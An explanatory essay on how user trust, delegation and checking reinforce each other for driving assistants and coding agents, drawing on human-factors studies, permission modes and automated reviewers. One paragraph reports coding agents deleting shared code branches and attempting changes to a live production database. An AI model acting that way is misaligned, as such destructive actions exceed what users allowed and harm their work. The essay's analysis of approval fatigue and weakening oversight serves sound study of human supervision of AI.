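# How user trust and the autonomy of AI products feed on each other

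## Trust, delegation and checking in products that act for their users

Some products act for their users. A driving assistant steers and brakes. A coding agent, a program that uses a large language model to do software work, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. These products make mistakes, and the main safeguard is usually the user, who must watch the road, approve the commands or test the result. How carefully users do this depends on how much they trust the product. Their trust depends in turn on what they have seen it do, and they see very little once they stop checking. Researchers have studied this feedback loop for decades, first with pilots and plant operators and now with drivers and programmers.

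A driver whose new car can hold its lane and its distance on the motorway might spend the first week with both hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road, ready to correct it. The car needs no correcting, so in the second week she turns the assistant on for her commute as well as for long trips, and by the end of the month she is answering messages at 110 kilometres an hour. A programmer's first month with a coding agent can go much the same way. He begins by reading every command before he approves it. After a few hundred harmless ones he approves without reading, then switches off the prompts for file edits, then hands over whole features instead of single functions. By then he checks only whether the tests pass.

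Both people are invented, but real users have the same habit. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried Autopilot in the weeks before the first fatal American crash involving it, in 2016. McNeill wrote in an email that he had grown so comfortable that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

The loop behind these stories has three links:

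1. Trust raises delegation. Delegation is what the user hands over: which tasks, for how long, and with what freedom to act. People hand more to a product they expect to do well.
2. Delegation lowers checking. Checking is any effort to find out whether an action is right, from watching the road to testing code. Someone who has handed a job over tends to turn to something else.
3. Lower checking raises trust. An error that nobody notices looks just like a success, so the product's record, as the user knows it, improves even when its performance has not.

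The third link closely resembles what psychologists call learned carelessness, the growing inattention that follows repeated lapses with no visible bad result. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and automated systems, describes the whole circle as a closed-loop process. Operators who rely on a system can watch it work, which builds their trust. But they may monitor a highly trusted system less often, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. Distrust also sustains itself, because people rarely use a system they distrust and so see little evidence that could change their minds.

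The links in this loop do not always hold. A user can delegate more and also check more, as a careful manager does with a promising new employee. Some errors are obvious even when nobody is checking, such as a program that will not start. The loop needs errors that go unnoticed for a while, such as a missed hazard that happened to hurt nobody or a security hole in code that otherwise works.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

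Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the behaviour of letting a system do the job. They define trust as the expectation that something or someone will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Comparing trust with performance requires expressing trust as a quantity, and the most useful quantity is the user's belief about how reliably the product will do what is asked.

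The distinction between trust and reliance matters because reliance can change while trust stays the same. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because switching it on takes too long. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. Lee and See report that operators tend to choose manual control when they are confident in themselves but not in the machine, and automatic control when the reverse holds. So a driver's daily use of her assistant does not show that she trusts it, since she may use it because she is tired.

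Trust is calibrated when it matches the product's actual reliability on the task. Lee and See plot trust against the system's capability. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it, and distrust, or undertrust, below. Trust can also match a product's average reliability but be too high or too low in a particular situation. If a driving assistant handles 99 motorway trips in 100 but does badly at roadworks, a driver who trusts it equally in both settings trusts it too much at roadworks. Lee and See call the degree to which trust varies with such differences between functions, situations and moments its specificity.

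Miscalibrated trust starts to hurt when it changes whether a user checks the agent's work. Suppose that a coding agent gets 5 edits in 100 wrong. Checking an edit takes one minute and always catches an error in time, while a missed error takes an hour to repair. Each check then saves three minutes of repairs on average. A user who believes that the agent gets only 1 edit in 100 wrong expects a check to save 36 seconds, and skips it. Over 100 edits, this user saves 100 minutes of checking and loses 300 to repairs. A user who puts the error rate at 3 in 100 also trusts the agent too much, but still finds every check worth making and loses no time by the misjudgment.

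Trust overshoot, the more harmful error, occurs when a user trusts an agent more than its reliability warrants and so checks its work too little. Undertrust wastes effort on too much checking. If the agent gets 1 edit in 100 wrong but the user believes it gets 5 wrong, the user spends 100 minutes checking those edits to prevent an hour of repairs.

Overshoot and undertrust describe the user's state of mind. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) provide the standard terms for the behaviour that often follows, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because of repeated false alarms. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted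 off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

In addition to use, misuse and disuse, Parasuraman and Riley describe abuse, in which the people who build and install machines automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is left with whatever tasks have not been automated. They hold that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which makes it hard to blame either entirely on the user.

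### Two ladders of autonomy

How much harm an unchecked error can do depends partly on the product's depth of autonomy, meaning how far it acts before a person must approve, watch or take over. The common scale for cars comes from an engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts systems into six levels by how they divide the work of driving between car and person.

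| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | No sustained driving, though it may warn or brake in an emergency | Drive |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2, partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch for hazards and supervise at all times |
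| 3, conditional driving automation | Does all the driving under set conditions | Stay ready to take over when the system asks |
| 4, high driving automation | Does all the driving under set conditions, and reaches a safe state by itself if something fails | Nothing |
| 5, full driving automation | Does the same wherever a typical human driver could drive | Nothing |

The boundary that matters most for trust is between Levels 2 and 3 of driving automation. At Level 2, according to PAVE's consumer handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the person is still driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". They must watch the road as closely as if they were operating the car themselves. At Level 3, they may stop supervising as long as they can respond to a request to take over.

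SAE International defines each level of driving automation by the role the system's designers expect the driver to play, regardless of what the driver actually does. If a driver stops watching the road at Level 2, the car is still operating at Level 2, not Level 3, and nobody is supervising it.

Coding agents have a ladder too, made of permission settings. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the manual for the company's agent Claude Code, lists the modes and what runs in each of them without the user's approval. Leaving out some variants, the rungs are these:

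- **Approve each action.** In Manual mode the agent reads files freely but shows a permission prompt, a request for approval, before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. A variant lets file edits through, and the user looks them over afterwards.
- **Approve a plan.** The agent studies the code and proposes what it will do, and changes nothing until the user agrees. The user can then go on approving edits one by one or let the agent carry out the whole plan with far fewer interruptions.
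- **Automated reviewer.** In auto mode a second model screens actions in the user's place and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the request.
- **No approval.** The agent runs nearly everything unreviewed. Anthropic recommends this only inside isolated machines.

OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, offers a similar choice between approval by the user, approval by a separate reviewing agent, and full access. By default it works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and needs approval only to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of using a reviewing agent with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7.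 After 4 of the refusals, Codex found a safer way by itself, so only 3 of the 10,000 actions ended with a question to the user.

A single ladder of autonomy levels shows how freely an agent can act without asking, but not how much its actions can affect, which a sandbox limits. An agent that never asks permission on a sealed test machine may be less dangerous than one that sometimes asks but is connected to a company's live database. SAE International makes the same distinction for cars by pairing each level with an operational design domain, the roads, speeds and weather for which the maker designed the feature. A Level 4 shuttle on a short enclosed track can be easier to engineer than a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and rain.

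Cars and coding agents also differ in who sets the level of autonomy. A car's maker fixes the level of each feature and the driver can't change it, so a driver who trusts a feature too much shows it by neglecting to pay attention when the level requires it. A programmer can raise the level with a keystroke, and some permission prompts in Claude Code include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A programmer's excess trust can therefore appear openly as a looser setting or stay hidden in approvals given without reading. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five levels after the user's role, including collaborator, approver and observer, and lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" among the open design questions.

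### Why this is an economic problem

Checking an agent's work takes up some of the time and attention that users wanted the product to save. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that users of an agent must both get the work done and oversee the system doing it. A driver-assistance system that requires drivers to watch the road as closely as before makes driving more comfortable but doesn't save them time.

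Errors by products that act for their users can lose money and, on the road, kill people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents inside the company, including an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and another that attempted changes to a live production database. According to Kahn and colleagues, the American road safety regulator investigated Tesla's Autopilot and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. Such crashes may also kill people who never chose to trust the car. A driver who weighs only her own risk against her own effort will check too little from their point of view, even if her trust is perfectly calibrated.

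The supplier decides where most users start. A carmaker determines the level of its system and defines its proper use. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on several of its paid plans would begin with the automated reviewer instead of permission prompts, unless the user had already chosen otherwise (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). By late November the same default covered ordinary terminal sessions on every plan. A change like this gives the product more autonomy for many users at once, including those whose trust in it has not changed. The supplier also gains when people use the product more, and may bear only part of the loss when it fails.

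Users can have good reasons to trust a product more over time. Products improve, sometimes from one month to the next, so a user who overestimated a product in spring may underestimate it by autumn. Users also learn how good the product is and which jobs to keep for themselves. Someone who checks the thousandth routine edit as closely as the first is probably wasting effort. Lee and See accept that checking a reliable system only occasionally can be the best policy, since it balances the effort of monitoring against the chance of failure.

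A change in habits does not by itself show whether users trust a product too much. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows Claude Code working on its own for longer, which is equally consistent with users correctly learning that the product has improved and with users trusting it more than they should. Telling these apart requires knowing what the trust is based on. A programmer who read two hundred edits closely and found two mistakes has good evidence for an error rate of around 1 in 100. One who approved two hundred edits without reading them may believe the error rate is the same or lower, with almost no evidence.

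## How trust turns into delegation

People tend to hand a task to a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves. The classic evidence comes from experiments that Lee and Moray published in 1992 and 1994. Participants ran a simulated pasteurising plant and could switch its controllers between automatic and manual. They rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant by hand. Meanwhile, the researchers introduced faults and recorded how much each person used the automatic controllers.

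*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), the dissertation behind this work, describes four experiments. In the first, a fault affected trust over several trials. In the second, trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias for or against automation together accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. The third found the same pattern under different faults, and the biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation. The fourth examined which information operators looked at and found that they more often monitored the controllers they distrusted.

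People who trust a system equally can still make different choices about using it, because they differ in how much they trust themselves. Two drivers may believe that a parking assistant succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. A driver who succeeds in 5 of 10 by herself has good reason to use it, while one who succeeds in 9 of 10 does not.

### Gao and Lee's model

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned this comparison into a model that runs step by step. It starts from C, the automation's actual capability. The user's belief, B, is an estimate of that capability. Trust, T, is an attitude that the belief shapes, and it follows the belief with a lag. Once performance has been steady for a while, trust settles around the level of the belief.

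When the user can see how the automation performs, belief moves part of the way towards the true capability:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁) × [C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

The number b₁, which is at least 1, measures how poorly the interface conveys performance. At b₁ = 1, the user's belief immediately matches the actual performance. At b₁ = 2, it closes half the gap at each step, and at b₁ = 100, the user barely notices a gradual change.

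When the user cannot see how the automation performs, belief slides back towards the first impression, B(0):

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₀) × [B(0) − B(n−1)]

A large b₀ makes this slide slow. Trust then mixes its own previous value with the new belief:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × B(n) + noise

Here s is the weight of the new belief, and the noise stands for everything else that moves trust from moment to moment. Self-confidence, SC, follows the same formula, with the user's belief about their own manual skill in place of the belief about the automation. The preference for automation is the difference between the two:

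P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

The user switches to automatic control only when P rises above a threshold θ, and back to manual control only when P falls below −θ. Between the two thresholds, the user stays in the current mode. Each choice determines what the user sees next, which affects the user's next belief.

### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee tested the model on data from an earlier experiment with 24 operators of a simulated orange juice plant. The operators tried to produce as much as possible without burning the juice. Each four-minute trial began under automatic control, which the operators could switch off at any time. Faults in either the automatic or the manual controls grew over runs of ten trials. Some operators heard a continuous sound that tracked the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise.

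The researchers simulated 100 operators over 28 trials and compared how the simulated and real groups divided their time between automatic and manual control. The model explained 74% to 79% of the variance, depending on the condition. It also reproduced the average trust ratings, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the model performs, because Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly by searching for a good fit to the same data. Their tests with other values are more informative. The real operators usually spent a whole trial in one mode, and the model reproduces this through its threshold, θ. With θ at 0, the simulated operators kept switching between modes and the fit dropped to 6%. With θ at 0.7, they never revised their first choice and the fit dropped to 4%. The lag in trust mattered much less. In one condition, the model explained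 79% of the variance with the chosen value, s = 0.5, and still explained 77% when trust followed belief immediately (s = 1).

In the simulations, operators become more likely to use automatic control as their trust rises relative to their self-confidence, following an S-shaped curve similar to the one in the earlier experiments. Under Gao and Lee's fitted formula, an operator whose trust and self-confidence are equal uses the automation about 61% of the time, which reflects a bias towards automatic control in this task. The figure rises to 88% when trust is 0.3 higher than self-confidence and falls to 25% when trust is 0.3 lower.

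Gao and Lee acknowledge that a single number for capability is too simple for most complex systems, and that the model needs testing on other tasks. Another gap, for products such as coding agents, is that the model has a parameter for how clearly the interface shows performance but none for how closely the user examines it.

### A fault that does not change the user's mind

The threshold can keep a user with automation that has become worse than manual control. Suppose that the user's self-confidence is 0.5 and accurate, and that belief and trust both start at 0.8. Preference is then 0.3, above the threshold of 0.27 that Gao and Lee used, so the automation is on. Its capability now falls to 0.4 and stays there. With s = 0.5, b₁ = 2 and the noise at zero, the user's state changes as follows:

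| Step | Belief | Trust | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.425 | 0.475 | −0.025 |
| 5 | 0.413 | 0.444 | −0.056 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.408 | −0.092 |
| In the long run | 0.400 | 0.400 | −0.100 |

By step 4 the user trusts the automation less than their own skill. But preference settles at −0.1 and never falls to −0.27, so the user never takes back control, even though manual control has been better since the fault began. Trust ends up perfectly calibrated, so the user knows the automation is slightly worse, but the difference is too small to make them switch.

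This user would take over only if capability fell below 0.23. If it fell to 0.1, for example, preference would drop below the threshold at the fifth step. So the model predicts that users will tolerate a modest decline in performance but take over after a collapse.

Noise weakens this result. Gao and Lee set the threshold at 1.9 times the standard deviation of the noise in preference, which puts that deviation at about 0.14. With this much noise, a preference that averages −0.1 would fall below −0.27 on roughly one step in seven. The user would then soon take over, so the threshold would delay the correction but not prevent it.

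### Automation that only proves itself in use

Conversely, a user may decline automation that is good. Users can judge some automation without relying on it. Gao and Lee's example is radar in air traffic control, which controllers can watch even when they do not accept what it reports. Other automation, like the automatic sorter on a photocopier, can only be judged by using it. Driving assistants and coding agents are mostly of this kind.

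A user with a self-confidence of 0.5 might initially believe that an agent's capability is 0.2 when it is actually 0.9. Preference is then −0.3, so the user works by hand. If the user could see the agent's performance even while working by hand, belief would climb towards 0.9 and, with the same parameters as before, the user would switch to the agent at the fifth step. If the user can see its performance only by using it, belief and trust both stay at 0.2, however good the agent is. Noise would rarely make the user switch, because it would have to raise preference by 0.57, which happens on about one step in 4,000.

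First impressions therefore matter more for such products. A user who began with high hopes and gave up after a fault will slowly regain that optimism and may try again, but one who expected little from the start has no optimism to regain. The same product can end up with both loyal users and people who firmly refuse to use it, and these differences affect where the feedback between trust and autonomy settles.

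Gao and Lee simulated automation that fails and then recovers. Operators who could always see its performance returned to it after some delay, but many who could see its performance only while using it kept to manual control. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference could explain conflicting results in earlier studies. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, trust did not fully recover after the automatic control of a pump improved, while participants in other studies started using repaired automation again without delay.

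### Experiments on delegating to AI

Later experiments with AI support both halves of the comparison. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 American adults to spot grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. On each of 30 trials, participants either answered themselves or chose to let a simulated AI answer for them. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. After every trial, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

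Participants delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. In a statistical model with both factors, a 10-point increase in a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegation by about 21%, and a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. The two effects are similar in size and opposite in direction, as the formula P = T − SC predicts.

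Biswas and colleagues also compared participants' beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Under this rule, people should move their estimate by the gap between the new result and what they expected, divided by the total amount of evidence, including the new answer. Suppose someone gives the AI a 50% chance of being correct and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on nine earlier answers. One more correct answer should raise the estimate by 5 points. Participants moved their estimates about half as far as the rule required. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who left a task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next one about 3 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy at grammar had no bearing on its accuracy at travel planning. For the same reason, a programmer impressed by an agent's documentation might let it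 work on a database too soon.

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports what looks like a far stronger link. The researchers asked 56 students and others at a Milan university, all used to AI, to judge an AI's answers to questions about the order of events in seven short videos. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said whether, on a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it and verify the result, or delegate fully.

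In the Milan study by Chiatti and colleagues, when a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds that they chose a stronger form of delegation were 14.97 times as high. That would raise a 9% chance to about 60%. A similar step in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 25 points out of 100, multiplied the odds by only about 1.6. Much of the gap is probably statistical, because Chiatti and colleagues compared each person with themselves, while the other analysis pooled people with very different habits, which shrinks such ratios. The behaviour also differed, since participants in Milan only stated an intention, moments after rating their trust and with no consequences, while those in the other experiment made real choices that could affect their pay.

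Even so, high trust seldom led to full delegation in the Milan study. Participants delegated fully on 3 of 175 trials with a trust rating of 2 or lower, 18 of 153 with a rating of 3, and 27 of 64 with the top rating of 4. They kept control on 79.3% of trials rated 3 or 4, mostly by choosing to verify, but people who intend to verify may not actually do so.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed people delegating work to a coding agent. Twenty professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will quit, using data that did not record who had quit. The researchers surveyed participants' expertise and trust beforehand, then used recordings of the sessions to assess how much each person delegated to the agent.

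Self-confidence seems to have mattered more than trust here. Four of the five participants with little expertise and little trust left the implementation to the agent, compared with two of the seven with plenty of both. One sceptical designer said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." In Gao and Lee's terms, her trust was low but her self-confidence was lower. The groups are tiny, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

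### Why stated trust often fails to predict behaviour

The novices in that study also delegated more than their self-ratings suggested. Before the session, participants rated how involved they usually stay when working with AI on a five-point scale, and the researchers later rated their actual involvement on the same scale. The 12 novices overstated their involvement by 1.08 points on average, while the eight experts were close to accurate. Some of the gap may be because participants rated their usual work and the session's task was unfamiliar.

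People who trust automation more do not necessarily use it more. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and reliance on it, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance when reliability improved.

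In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators performed four simulated flight tasks at once and could switch on automation for each. Neither their general inclination to trust technology nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used the automation. Their use depended on the type of task, and they handed over tracking and resource management most readily. With so few participants, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust.

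People sometimes rely on an AI even when they trust human experts more. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's competence because it invented facts and was weak at mathematics, and they thought better of human experts. They still relied on AI because social barriers made the experts harder to approach. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received no feedback relied on good and bad advisers alike, although their ratings showed some awareness of the difference. Trust can also mean different things. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust in a conversational AI, and only trust in its competence predicted whether people followed it, with a modest standardised effect of 0.209.

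Much of this evidence is compatible with the loop, which requires that the same user delegates more as their own trust grows. A low correlation across people is weak evidence against this, because people also differ in skill, workload and habit. A cautious expert may trust an agent more than a hurried beginner does and still use it less. Studies that follow the same people over time, such as Lee's and the one in Milan, find a clearer connection. But reliance rises slowly when reliability improves, which is evidence against a tight link. A rise in trust seems to produce a smaller rise in delegation, and sometimes none until trust crosses a threshold.

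### What else makes people delegate

Delegation can also increase without an increase in trust. In the Milan study, after the researchers accounted for trust, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by 22% with each successive video, roughly tripling over the seven videos. Trust itself showed no such trend. Chiatti and colleagues could not tell whether participants were learning the task, growing comfortable with the AI or getting tired.

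Defaults are another cause of delegation. In Gao and Lee's model, users between the thresholds keep whichever setting they started with. For example, a user with self-confidence of 0.5 and trust of 0.6 stays with automation if it is already on, and with manual control if it is not. If programmers behave this way, many will keep the automated reviewer that Claude Code now starts with.

A heavy workload also encourages delegation. When the simulator prompted the aviators to switch on automation, they were more likely to agree if their mental workload was high. Chiatti and colleagues note that a user may delegate to a less trusted system when time is short or working alone is demanding. For example, a programmer with a deadline might accept risks from an agent that he would otherwise refuse.

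Permission prompts can be tiresome enough to make users delegate more even when their trust hasn't grown. A user who has approved fifty harmless commands may switch the prompts off just to stop the interruptions. Ma and colleagues observe that agent interfaces increasingly make it easy to waive approvals. A rise in auto-approve rates is therefore weak evidence of a rise in trust, unless other evidence shows whether users acted out of confidence or irritation.

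These other causes can start the loop without any change in trust. A new default or a busy month may lead someone to hand over more work. If they then check less and notice fewer errors, their trust may rise to match how much they already delegate.

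## Why people check less once they have delegated

Part of the drop in checking that follows delegation is good economics. A check takes time, and it pays only when it is likely enough to prevent a loss. Let q be the user's believed chance that an action contains an error that a check would catch. Let L be the loss if that error gets through, and c the cost of the check. On average, the user gains from checking when

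q × L > c

which means that checking pays when q is above c/L.

Some invented figures illustrate the rule. A programmer whose time is worth $48 an hour needs half a minute to check one of an agent's edits, so each check costs $0.40. An error that gets through costs $20 to fix. He can expect checking to save money if he believes that more than 2% of the edits contain a catchable error, since 0.40/20 = 0.02. The table shows his costs over 1,000 edits if he knows the true error rate and checking an edit always catches any error in it.

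| Error rate | Cost of checking every edit | Cost of checking none | Better choice | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400 | $1,000 | Check | 0 |
| 3% | $400 | $600 | Check | 0 |
| 1.9% | $400 | $380 | Don't check | 19 |
| 1% | $400 | $200 | Don't check | 10 |

So a user can be right to check a better product less, even if more errors then get through. When the error rate falls from 3% to 1.9%, the programmer stops checking and lets through 19 errors instead of none, but is still $20 better off. A rise in missed errors therefore does not prove that users have become careless.

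The table leaves out harm to other people. If each error also costs a customer $20, checking is worthwhile for the programmer and customer together when the error rate is above 1%. A programmer who ignores the customer's loss will skip worthwhile checks when the rate is between 1% and 2%.

Delegation can also make each check more expensive. While the programmer is watching the agent, a check takes him half a minute. Once he has turned to something else, he must interrupt that work and figure out what the agent has been doing. If that doubles the cost to $0.80, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 4%, so he may stop checking an agent with a 3% error rate even though he trusts it no more than before. Larger stakes make checking worthwhile at lower error rates. If an error could destroy data worth $20,000, the original $0.40 check is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.002%.

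Checking also shows the user how often the product goes wrong, a benefit the rule leaves out. That can justify an occasional check even when the user believes the error rate is below the threshold.

### Divided attention

People rarely calculate thresholds, and they miss many errors without deciding to skip a check. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine and corrected faults. When the system failed to correct a fault, participants had to notice and step in. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

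Participants detected 33% of the failures when reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught nearly every failure, whether or not reliability varied.

The single-task result fits the checking rule. Someone with nothing else to do can look at the engine gauges with almost no effort, but someone who is also steering has to take their eyes off that task. The effort of checking does not so easily explain the gap between 33% and 82%, because a glance at the gauges took the same effort in both conditions. Perhaps the changes in reliability kept reminding people that the automation could fail.

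The automation in that experiment failed much more often than most real systems do. *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested a more realistic case in which the automation failed only once, early or late in a half-hour session. Participants who also had other tasks were more likely to miss the failure than those who only monitored, and they did worse when it came late.

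Experience offers limited protection against complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found it in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. According to the review, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They usually do when someone has delegated a job in order to do something else. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) similarly reports that experts in several fields tend to perform worse when an AI gives them a bad prediction.

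Trust also seems to matter. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes experiments in which people solved puzzles with an AI assistant that sometimes gave wrong answers. People who generally trusted technology more were more likely to accept the wrong answers, while those who enjoy thinking hard were more likely to reject them. These are differences between people, so they do not show that a person checks less as their own trust grows.

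### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, objected that a missed failure does not show that someone monitored too little. A person with several instruments can look at only one at a time, so even the best schedule leaves each instrument unwatched for a while, and a failure may happen then. The programmer in the table who faces a 1% error rate misses all ten errors and has still made the right choice. Moray and Inagaki argued that researchers should call someone complacent only if that person checks less often than a standard of good monitoring requires.

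By this test, the 33% detection rate from 1993 is not enough to show complacency, because it doesn't measure how often people looked or how often they should have looked. The comparison with variable reliability is more informative, since participants in that condition caught far more failures while doing the same tasks. But they may have given more attention to the engine than it needed, and too little to steering or fuel.

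Later researchers responded by measuring directly how much people checked. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 participants run a simulated process control system with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. For each fault, they worked out which readings were needed to confirm the diagnosis and recorded which of these each participant opened. A participant who opened all of them had fully verified the aid's advice.

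Participants generally checked too little to fully verify the aid's diagnoses. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, some participants followed it, and they had tended to check less than the others. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, though still not everything. This suggests that seeing the aid fail reduces complacency in a way that practice alone does not.

Bahner and colleagues answered part of the objection by measuring what people looked at instead of inferring it from what they missed. But full verification is a standard of thoroughness and may not be the best policy. That standard would count the programmer with a 1% error rate as complacent, even though checking every edit would take him more effort than it saved.

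*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* comes closer to what Moray and Inagaki asked for. It calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and penalizes departures from it. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability was no reason to look less often. When the model was applied to earlier data, people using constant, highly reliable automation incurred larger penalties for how they monitored it. This is better evidence of a real lapse, though it depends on the model setting the right penalties.

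### Looking without seeing

Some people look at evidence that an aid is wrong and still follow its advice. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied participants who followed a wrong diagnosis from a similar aid. Some had not opened all the readings they needed, but others had opened the readings that contradicted the diagnosis. The researchers proposed that people in the second group may notice the contradiction and discount it, or may look at the readings without taking in what they mean.

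Records of what people open can therefore overstate how well they check. A programmer who expects an edit to be fine may scroll through every line and still miss the one that deletes the wrong file. Under the checking rule, his check costs the full $0.40 but has little chance of catching the error.

Errors also become harder to spot as they become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It happens partly because people who seldom find anything give up each search sooner.

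If the programmer's checks followed the same pattern, a better agent would make each check less effective. A check that catches 93% of errors is worth making when the total error rate is above about 2.2%, while one that catches 70% is worth making only above about 2.9%. Users of reliable products would then have less reason to check, and would be more likely to miss an error when they did.

Mitchell and colleagues describe similar problems among people who supervise AI agents. Users who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to them. Experienced developers also use shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic tests of individual parts of a program.

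Such shortcuts can be sensible as long as users remember what they leave out. Suppose an agent makes errors in 4% of its edits and the tests catch 30% of those errors. About 2.8% of the edits that pass still contain an error. This is above the 2% threshold, so reading each passing edit is worth the $0.40 it costs if a careful reading would catch the remaining errors. A programmer who treats passing the tests as proof that an edit is correct will stop checking too soon.

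### Do people try less hard when the AI is better?

Economists describe the same problem as one of effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who uses an AI to help decide whether a job applicant is good enough. The recruiter can follow the AI or spend an amount of effort, C, to find out the right answer for certain. A correct decision is worth 1, so the effort is worthwhile when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds C. This is the checking rule with the loss from a wrong decision set to 1.

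In this model, a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. Suppose C is 0.2. If the AI has a 30% chance of being wrong about an applicant, the recruiter investigates and always decides correctly. If the chance is only 15%, the recruiter follows the AI and is right 85% of the time. The recruiter is better off with the more accurate AI, since 0.85 is more than the 0.80 left after subtracting C for the effort of investigating. But the employer, who doesn't make that effort, gets more wrong decisions.

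Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications. They had to judge whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level, and the applications used data from an international survey that had measured it. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with an AI that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or perfect, or with no AI. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, then assessed the other 32 without feedback, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

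Recruiters with the 85% AI followed its advice in about 74% of cases, compared with 53% for those with the 75% AI. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, while those with no AI spent about 20 seconds and those with the 85% AI spent slightly less than that. So the experiment shows that people work harder with an AI they know to be weak, but not that a good AI made them work less than they would have alone.

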